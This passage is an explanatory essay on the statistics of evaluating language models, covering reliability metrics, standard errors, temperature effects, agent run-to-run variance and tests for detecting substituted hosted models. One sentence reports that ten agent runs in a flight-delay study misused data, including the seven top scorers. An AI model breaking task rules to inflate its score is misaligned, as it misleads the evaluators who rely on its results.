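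The main measure is family pass^4. A model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly on all four attempts, for 16 right answers in total. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

DeepMind sampled each prompt six times, two more than the measure needs. The standard way to use all six samples is to apply the pass^k formula to each prompt and multiply the four results. If DeepMind did this, a single wrong answer among a family's 24 would cut the family's score from 1 to one third. The prompt with five correct answers out of six would score $\binom{5}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$, or one third, and the other three prompts would each score 1.

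The fall from about 97% to 85.8% is smaller than it would be if mistakes were random. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time, so the best models' mistakes must be concentrated in relatively few families. About 73% of wrong answers across the test came from misperceiving an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a position.

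These scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because DeepMind kept only seeds that a model had already got wrong. It ran each candidate four times on each of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) and rejected it if all 20 answers were correct. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, easy for people, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. A random sample of easy questions would include many that none of the five missed, so scores on it would presumably be higher. The choice of models could also affect the ranking. If most of the mistakes that qualified questions for the test came from one developer's models, the test would probably be harder for that developer's later models as well.

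The filter was not very strict, however. A question that all five models get right 97% of the time still has a 46% chance of producing at least one mistake in 20 attempts. Some seeds probably passed the filter because of an occasional mistake, which is the unreliability the test is meant to measure. Others may expose a real weakness in one model.

According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top five models scored higher on a single attempt, so the 85.8% doesn't show that a person would do better over 16 answers.

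The test is evidence that the leading models sometimes fail at simple tasks, but not that they can't do them, because each of the top five solved every family at least once.

### What repeated failure shows

If a model's true success rate on a task is *p*, the probability that it fails 30 independent attempts in a row is $(1-p)^{30}$. This is about 4% when *p* is 10%, so 30 failures make a rate much above 10% unlikely. But the probability is about 21% when *p* is 5%, and more than 50% when *p* is 2%.

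The upper limit on a model's success rate is usually set at the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of every attempt failing. For 30 failures in 30 attempts, this is 9.5%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all failures. The same calculation applies to claims that a model succeeds every time, since 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

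Whether a 10% success rate matters depends on the consequences of a failure. Someone who can check answers automatically has a 96% chance of getting at least one success in 30 attempts. For that person, the model is nearly as useful as one that always succeeds, apart from the cost of the extra attempts. An evaluator who called the task impossible after 30 failures would badly mislead them.

The statistical limit also applies only to the set-up that the evaluator used, and changing the set-up can affect the result far more than extra attempts. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model learns how unfamiliar interactive environments work, and the score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness from OpenAI. Willison explains that OpenAI's harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request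 to the next and shortens long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The run with OpenAI's harness also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Someone who saw only the 62.7% might have concluded that Astra couldn't handle the harder parts of the test, when much of the problem was that the harness discarded its reasoning. The higher score is also limited, because it measures Astra together with software that a customer may not use. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, now plans to publish both results side by side, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That seems like the right solution, because neither score alone describes what the model can do.

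A model's success or failure also depends on the prompt's wording and the model's reasoning effort. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that many models were still sensitive to superficial rewording of a prompt. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 judged prime numbers much better when the prompt told it to think step by step. In *Humanity's First Exam*, more reasoning helped much less on image questions than on text questions. Failing a text question at low effort is therefore weak evidence of inability, while failing an image question at every effort setting is somewhat stronger evidence.

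The test may also be flawed, as it was in many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. More runs would have made o3's inability seem more certain without helping to explain the failures. Refusals, safety filters and output limits can also produce many misleading failures. An evaluator should read some of the failed answers before counting them.

Ten attempts with each of three different prompts are therefore usually a better way to look for an ability than 30 attempts with one. The limit for each prompt is looser, about 26%, but the chance of finding a prompt that works is much higher. If the model still fails with good tools and high effort on a task that people have checked is solvable, it is reasonable to say that nobody has yet got the model to do it. Concluding that the model cannot do it requires assuming that nobody will find a better set-up, and the ARC-AGI-3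 result shows how risky that assumption is.

### The Sparks paper

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which presented GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do anything the human mind can. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quotes the claim that GPT-4 could solve "novel and difficult tasks" in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law, psychology and other fields.

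Much of the evidence consisted of individual examples, several of which appear in Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article. When Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top. It also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes and a program that drew a unicorn. After the researchers deleted the code for the unicorn's horn, GPT-4 restored it at their request.

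The horn example is better evidence than the drawing alone, because GPT-4 had to identify what was missing from a particular program. But each of these examples shows only that the model did something once, and the claim about a wide range of new and difficult tasks needs a success rate. Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, said at the time that such behaviours were "not always consistent".

Outsiders couldn't measure the rate because Bubeck and his colleagues had used an early version of GPT-4 that nobody else could query, from before OpenAI fine-tuned it to avoid hate speech and other unwanted output. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful, so a bad answer to the egg puzzle from that version would not have counted against the paper.

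Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the paper an example of big companies using the format of a research paper for publicity. He pointed out that the researchers described their approach in the introduction as subjective and informal, and acknowledged that it might not meet the standards of rigorous scientific evaluation. They deserve credit for this caveat, which would have been enough for a paper that only reported interesting behaviour. But it fits badly with a title about general intelligence, which Bubeck and his colleague Peter Lee said they chose partly to capture other researchers' imagination.

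Marcus, in *The Sparks of AGI?*, argued that the paper's core claim "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny" because OpenAI had disclosed neither the architecture nor the training data. Without the data, nobody outside the company could tell whether a task was new to the model or similar to something in its training data. He also thought the claim too vague to test, since almost any program could count as an early and incomplete AGI. The objection about training data is strongest against the paper's description of tasks as "novel". It is weaker against the claim that GPT-4 produced these answers, which requires only that readers trust the researchers' transcripts.

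Later models have gone far beyond the mathematics and coding in the Sparks paper. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and helped solve long-standing open problems. Bubeck and his colleagues were right to take their examples seriously, and anyone who dismissed them in the belief that language models would never do serious mathematics was wrong.

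That success shows what later systems can do. Because they are different models with different training, it can't supply the evidence missing in 2023 about how often the early GPT-4 would have stacked the eggs sensibly. Some of Marcus's complaints have held up better than others. He wrote that reliability was unsolved, and the best models still fall short of perfect scores on the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. As for AGI, ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop responded to Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 by saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

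## How to measure and report the uncertainty of a score

If the first team in the invented example had rerun its 500 questions the same afternoon, it would probably have scored close to, but not exactly, 72%. It would also have got a different score with 500 other questions of the same kind. The right margin of error depends on whether a claim is about those particular questions or about questions like them.

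### Variation between and within questions

Each question has a success rate *p*, the share of runs in which the model would get it right if the team repeated the test indefinitely. Let *B* be the variance of these rates across the questions. Let *W* be the within-question variance, which is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across the questions. This variance arises because the model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A question adds nothing to *W* if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most if the model gets it right half the time.

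The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For *n* questions and *K* runs, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{n}}$$

Extra runs reduce only the *W* term, while extra questions reduce both.

Suppose the model is right every time on 60% of the questions, never on 16%, and half the time on the other 24%. Its average is 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72, as in the example. The average of *p*² is 0.60 + 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.66, so *B* is 0.66 − 0.72² = 0.1416. *W* is 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06.

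*B* and *W* add up to 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016 for any model that scores 72%, so we can't estimate them separately from a single run. Two runs are enough for a rough estimate. A question's two marks differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *W* is about half the share of questions whose marks differ. In the example, the marks would differ on about 60 of the 500 questions.

### Was the fall from 72% to 69% a real change?

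Both teams used the same 500 questions. A hard question lowers both scores equally, so its difficulty cancels out when the teams subtract one score from the other. If they only want to know whether the service performs differently on these questions at the two dates, *B* drops out and only *W* remains. The standard error of the gap is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2W}{nK}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.06}{500}} \approx 0.0155$$

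or about 1.5 percentage points with one run per team. The 3-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 5% of the time, so this is borderline evidence of a change. With five runs per team, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and a 3-point gap between the two averages would be about 4.3 standard errors. Chance would produce that less than once in 50,000 times. (If nothing had changed, though, the gap would probably shrink as the teams added runs.)

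Many evaluators would instead use the binomial formula, which gives a score *s* a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. This comes to 2.0 points for the first team, 2.1 for the second and 2.9 for the gap between them, so the 3-point gap is only about 1.0 standard error. The formula would be right if each team had drawn its own 500 questions from a large pool and wanted to know whether the average over the whole pool had changed. It allows for the possibility that one team drew harder questions, which couldn't have happened here because both teams used the same ones.

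The answer depends heavily on *W*. If the model always got the same 360 questions right, *W* would be zero, and even one changed mark would mean that something was different. If it had a 72% chance of answering each question correctly, *W* would be 0.2016, and the gap would again be only about 1.1 standard errors.

With one run each, the teams also had only about an even chance of detecting a true 3-point fall in the service's score at the usual 5% significance level. Two runs each would have raised that chance to 78%. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point fall, each team would have needed 19 runs.

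### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that the usual standard error, which treats the questions as a random sample, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. A test can therefore show a clear difference between two models on its own questions without showing that they would differ on similar ones.

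*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues that evaluators usually care about the ability behind a score rather than the particular questions, so they have to include the variation between questions in the uncertainty. This is right for a claim that one model is better at mathematics than another, but not for a check of whether a service has changed, which only requires using the same questions both times.

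Keller and colleagues recommend the generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a right answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution. Fitting it to all the language models' answers together gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging does, if its assumptions hold. It also estimates each question's difficulty, which can help find faulty questions.

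The same method can separate *B* from *W*. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One asks questions about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models' performance on the table questions varied less from run to run but more from question to question than it did on the logic questions. An evaluator watching for changes in a service would therefore need fewer runs with the table questions.

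### Grouped questions and pooled runs

The standard error formula assumes that each question is drawn independently. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so 500 questions about 100 passages can provide little more information than 100 independent questions.

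*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method adapted from the social sciences, for tests with grouped questions. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when both scores are on the same side of the average and negative when they are on opposite sides.

Accounting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, grouping the versions of each problem nearly doubled the standard error. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals Meta published for Llama 3 on reading tests were probably too narrow.

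Repeated runs of one question also form a group. A team that runs 500 questions five times has 2,500 marks, and it may be tempted to put 2,500 into the binomial formula. In the invented example, this gives the wrong answer for both targets:

| Runs | Correct for these 500 questions | All marks pooled | Correct for similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.42 | 1.85 |
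| 5 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 1.70 |

*Standard error of the 72% score, in percentage points.*

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this mistake by running 16 models five times with each of two prompts on 99 recent programming problems. For a typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

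### Comparing marks question by question

When two models answer the same questions, Miller advises working with the difference between their marks on each question. The variance of the gap is then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_1 - p_2) + W_1/K + W_2/K}{n}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' success rates on a question, and both models get *K* runs. If the two "models" are one unchanged service at two dates, $p_1$ equals $p_2$ on every question, the first term is zero, and the formula is the one the two teams needed. Different models find different questions hard, so the first term doesn't vanish, but they usually agree enough for pairing to help. Miller works out a case with no within-question variance, success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Pairing then cuts the variance by a third. Even so, a test would need about 969 questions to have an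 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

Question-level marks also let the two teams estimate the uncertainty from one run each. Suppose again that 40 marks changed from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, an imbalance of 15. If the service hadn't changed, each changed mark would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the imbalance would typically be about the square root of the number of changes. For 65 changes, this standard error is about 8, so the actual imbalance is 1.9 standard errors. If only 15 marks had changed, all from right to wrong, the same two percentages would be 3.9 standard errors apart. With 100 changes one way and 85 the other, they would be only 1.1 apart. Because the result depends on the number of changes, this check is impossible if either team publishes only its percentage.

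### Why a temperature of zero is not a cure

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, where a service allows it, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Evaluators may want to use this setting because a model that gave the same answer every time would have a *W* of zero.

Take a true-or-false test on which the model's success rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. *B* is then 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so success rates above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. *B* rises to 1/4 and *W* falls to 0. Their sum is still 1/4, so a single run is no more precise. But at temperature 1 the evaluator could have averaged away most of the 1/6 with repeated runs, and at temperature zero that variance is part of *B*, which repetition can't reduce.

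The temperature setting can also bias the score. Suppose the questions' success rates have density 2*p* between 0 and 1, so higher rates are more common. The average score at temperature 1 is 2/3. Three quarters of the questions have a rate above one half, so the score at temperature zero is 3/4. Miller gets the same shift with rates spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and in his example *B* also rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

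Greedy decoding can raise or lower a real model's score relative to sampling. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with the average of many sampled runs. GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.6% on HumanEval, a programming test, with greedy decoding and averaged 84.1% with sampling. Qwen2-7B scored 83.5% on school mathematics with greedy decoding and averaged 72.0% with sampling. But Llama-3-8B did better with sampling on a test of general knowledge, 50.7% against 47.8%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a greedy score is close to how a product performs at its default setting.

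Miller prefers to remove *W* by reading the probability of the right answer directly from the model, but this works only for short answers and only when the provider returns probabilities. For the strongest closed models, the remaining option is repeated runs. If success rates are evenly spread, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

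### Predicting what the next team will get

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, reach the opposite conclusion about temperature because they instead want to know how close a repeat of a test will come to the first result. They gave six models two tests of compass directions, one with 100 simple questions (such as which way you are facing when watching the sunset) and one with 5,760 questions built from templates. They ran most of the tests 30 times with the default settings and 30 times at temperature zero, with a fixed seed where the service accepted one.

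They report a prediction interval, the range in which a future average should fall 95% of the time. If *s* is the standard deviation of the scores from *K* runs, the interval for the average of *K*′ future runs is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{K'}}$$

The multiplier *t* allows for the uncertainty in *s* itself. It is 12.7 after two runs, 4.3 after three and 2.8 after five.

Suppose the first team in the invented example had run its test five times and averaged 72%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. It could have predicted that another team's five-run average would fall within 1.9 points of 72%, so an average of 69% would have been surprising. It could have predicted only that another team's single run would fall within 3.3 points of 72%, a range that includes 69%.

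On the large test with default settings, five of the six models needed at most four runs to bring the full width of the interval below 1 point. On the small test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 3 model hadn't reached that width after 30 runs. Using a temperature of zero and a fixed seed never increased the number of runs needed, and Blackwell and colleagues recommend it unless the evaluator wants to test the default settings. But it also changed what they were measuring. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the large test rose from 55% to 59%, which supports Miller's warning about bias.

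A narrow prediction interval shows that the test is repeatable on the same questions. The interval is calculated only from the variation between runs, so it doesn't show how precisely the test measures a general skill. A score on 100 questions could have a very narrow interval and still be several points away from the model's average on similar questions.

### How many runs to buy

An evaluator who can collect 2,500 answers could ask 2,500 questions once each or 500 questions five times each. Asking more questions is better for estimating generalized accuracy. In the invented example, the standard error is 0.9 points with 2,500 questions and 1.75 points with 500. For comparing two dates on a fixed set, both choices give the same precision if *W* is the same, because the standard error then depends only on the total number of answers.

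Good questions cost money to write and check, however. If a new question costs *c* times as much as one answer, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\,c}$$

In the example, five runs would be best if a question cost about 59 times as much as an answer. The exact number of runs matters little, because the standard error changes slowly near the optimum.

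Zhou and colleagues also calculated that unlimited runs would reduce the variance by a factor of 1 + *W*/*B*, which ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across the models with consistent settings. For the median model, the interval for new problems could shrink by at most 14%. On average, a model either passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. They used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at a higher temperature.

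Their main reason for repeating a test is that a single run isn't enough to estimate *W*. They suggest starting with two or three runs, estimating *B* and *W*, and then using the rest of the budget for new problems. A team should estimate *W* from the marks on individual questions rather than from the spread of two or three total scores, because hundreds of questions give a much steadier estimate.

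A team may not need to repeat every question. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to run 880 programming tasks five times each when the budget covers only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. Their method runs every task once, then runs a random 220 of them a second time. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the skipped runs probably wouldn't have changed the score much, and the interval around the score can be narrower.

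They tested this by replaying recorded results from 16 model configurations. Compared with picking 1,100 of the planned runs at random, their method gave narrower intervals on average in 15 of the 16, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. They also prove that with one run per task, an evaluator can have exactly the right score and still have no valid way to give it a narrow interval. The method estimates the score on the planned tasks, so it doesn't help with claims about new ones.

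A report needs to state what each standard error covers as well as its size. The first team could have written "72.0% on 500 questions, five runs; standard error 0.5 points for these questions and 1.8 for similar questions". Miller also recommends reporting the number of groups when the questions are related and, for comparisons, the paired difference and its standard error.

### Run-to-run variation in tests of agents

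Agents take many steps, so an early difference can make two runs diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was about 1.5 points, which corresponds to a *W* of about 0.11, nearly twice the value in the invented example.

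Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread in any combination, but it lowered one model's average from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4%. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement at the 5% threshold:

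| Standard deviation between runs | 1-point improvement | 2-point improvement | 5-point improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points (lowest observed) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 points (median) | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 points (highest) | 51 | 13 | 3 |

These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in the test. Showing that an agent is better at programming in general also requires accounting for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which extra runs on the same tasks can't measure.

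A model can get the same score in two runs even when many individual results change. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web pages, reports that GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, although about 48 tasks (17.3%) had a different result the second time, with equal numbers gained and lost. The exact match was partly luck. If each of the 48 changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the totals would typically have differed by about 7 tasks, or 2.5 percentage points.

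*WatchPoint* (2026) tests a model on web programming with and without a simulated user, who gives feedback only after the first attempt has failed. First attempts should therefore score the same in both conditions. Even at temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks passed on the first attempt in one condition and failed in the other. This implies a *W* of about 0.058, almost exactly the value in the invented example.

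*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* converts the same quantity into a consistency score, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. This equals 1 − 4*W*, so the invented model would score 0.76. Across the 15 models tested, accuracy improved greatly, but overall reliability, which includes consistency, improved only slightly. An evaluator therefore can't assume that newer agents need fewer runs.

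Closed models differ a good deal in how much their scores vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), another web programming test, ran several of them three times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The scores of the latter two were only 0.001 apart, which is too small a gap to show which is better. The difference in standard deviation between the models is less certain, because three runs give only a coarse estimate of it.

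The problem is worst for a team that tests agents on one task of its own, because it has no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of an agent and an open-weight model 52 times each, scoring the results on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The standard deviation across identical runs of a typical pairing (0.0107) was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six average scores (0.0095). When two pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Comparing agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs each.

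Three runs were still useful for getting a better program, because keeping the best one that followed the rules reliably beat a single attempt. Checking that runs followed the rules was essential, because ten of the 312 runs had misused data, including the seven with the highest scores.

### What statistics can't repair

All these formulas assume that the runs are independent attempts by the same system. If a provider changes the model after three of five runs, and the true score is 72% before the change and 69% after it, the expected average is 70.8%, which is neither version's true score. The standard error would still look small. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka accept that their results include the effects of any changes to the hosted models during the runs, which they could not prevent or record. If a provider stored answers and returned them to repeated requests, *W* would appear to be zero,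 however variable the model was.

A very large spread can reveal some of these faults. With 500 questions and an average score of 72%, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed about 2.0 points if the answers are independent. If the scores from many runs vary much more than that, something such as a server fault or a new version has probably affected many questions at once. A small, lasting change between two dates doesn't widen the spread within either set of runs, so detecting it requires tests for a changed model.

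Contamination can make a score look more precise. A model tends to answer a memorised question correctly every time, so the question adds nothing to *W*, and the interval narrows around an inflated score.

A standard error also can't show which part of the set-up caused a difference. Blackwell and colleagues ran the 100-question test on GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The averages were 83.3% and 84.0%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1.3% of the time. The documentation suggested that the model version was the same, but the two services used different message formats and could have differed in ways that neither company disclosed. In the invented example, five runs per team would give a gap of 4.3 standard errors, which would almost rule out chance but would not rule out any of the other possible causes.

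## How to test whether the same model is still answering

An identity test is a statistical check of whether two sets of answers came from the same model and serving set-up. Suppose the first team in the invented example had saved a few hundred answers to some fixed prompts. When the second team got 69%, someone could have sent those prompts again with the first team's code and compared the new answers with the saved ones. This comparison would not use the second team's harness, so a clear difference would point to a change in the provider's service.

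Checking for exact matches doesn't work, because even an unchanged model words its answers differently. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several companies' copies of two open-weight models under greedy decoding, and no output exactly matched the one from their own copy. Evaluators can instead use a two-sample test. They assume that the answers from both dates come from the same probability distribution, and reject that assumption if the two sets differ more than random sampling would usually make them.

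### Model Equality Testing

The best-known test of this kind comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They took 25 random 100-character extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They collected an average of ten continuations per extract, or 250 from each version of the model being compared. Open-ended prompts work well because the versions can differ in many ways when answering them, whereas a question that both always answer with "Paris" can't distinguish them.

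The test then needs a kernel, a function *k* that scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The exact-match kernel scores 1 if the answers are identical and 0 otherwise. It works for short answers, but two 50-token continuations almost never match, even when they come from the same model. Gao and colleagues got better results with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Because this kernel treats each position separately, it can't distinguish a model that always writes "AA" or "BB" with equal probability from one that always writes "AB" or "BA" with equal probability.

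The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines these scores into one measure of distance:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)]$$

Here *y* and *y*′ are independent answers from *P*, *z* and *z*′ are independent answers from *Q*, and *E* means the average. If *P* and *Q* are the same, an answer from *P* is on average as similar to an answer from *Q* as to another answer from *P*, so the result is zero.

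On a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, a model might answer A 90% of the time in March and 80% in June. With the exact-match kernel, two March answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two June answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A March answer matches a June answer with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02.

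The evaluator has to estimate this from samples. About 200 answers at each date give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% with the same probability would take about 690 answers at each date.

A permutation test shows whether an estimated discrepancy is larger than chance would produce. Suppose the model answers A 180 times out of 200 in March and 160 times out of 200 in June. A program pools the 400 answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 200 and recalculates the discrepancy, then repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. About eight shuffles in 1,000 would produce a difference of 20 or more As between the groups, so the *p*-value is about 0.008.

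Instead of permutation, Gao and colleagues mostly drew many fresh pairs of samples from the reference model and measured the distance between the two samples in each pair. This needs many reference answers, which they had because they ran open-weight models themselves. Permutation gave the same trends in their checks, and it suits closed models better because it needs no extra requests.

The researchers tried the test on versions of five open-weight models that they had altered by quantising them (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) or by adding a hidden watermark to the text. With 250 answers each from the original and altered models, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, although the prompts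 were all Wikipedia text. A change aimed at one skill can therefore show up in unrelated answers.

### Audits of hosted models

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the real one as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that none of the companies heard about the work before publication.)

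A failed test doesn't mean that a company served the wrong model. Quantisation or a badly implemented sampling setting could also produce one.

Resellers of closed models may not serve the model they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to closed models, often in countries where the developers don't, and found them in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models through three of these services with LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of prompts and finds the closest match in a database of known models. LLMmap failed to recognise the advertised model at 11 of the 24 endpoints, and Model Equality Testing gave broadly similar results.

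Zhang and colleagues also ran both methods on endpoints they had built themselves, where they knew the right answer:

| Method | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

These error rates are too low to explain 11 failures out of 24. LLMmap is less reliable at naming the substitutes. It identified "GPT-5" at two of the services as GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet their accuracy on the 2025 AIME was only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5's. A model that small would probably have done far worse. LLMmap can only name models in its database, so the real substitute may have been a different model.

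Passing doesn't prove much either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed LLMmap's check at all three resellers, but its accuracy there on a set of medical questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but cut its reasoning short to save money.

A provider that substitutes a model only some of the time is much harder to catch. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from 8-bit versions of the same models. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. The squared discrepancy is proportional to the square of the substitute's share of answers, so a 20% mixture produces one twenty-fifth of the squared discrepancy of a complete substitution. Anthropic's routing fault, which affected 16% of Claude Sonnet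 4 requests in its worst hour, might have escaped a test like this.

### Tracking the probability of one token

Model Equality Testing is cheap enough for an occasional audit but expensive to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used far less text. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) that the service reported for the most likely tokens. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate between identical requests, as Fu and colleagues measured, so the method averages them over ten requests at each date. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the averages for token *i* at the two dates, and there are *m* tokens, the test statistic is

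$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

A permutation test then checks whether *S* is larger than expected by chance. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in altered copies of small open-weight models. Based on the paper's token counts and prices, a comparison costs about 0.03 cents, against 33 cents for Model Equality Testing.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation. This is some of the best evidence that fixed OpenAI models mostly stay unchanged, although it is compatible with up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Small changes could also have been missed, because the alarm required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations. The threshold was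 this strict because an hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year at every endpoint.

The method needs token probabilities, which the strongest closed models don't return. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them.

### Methods that need only text

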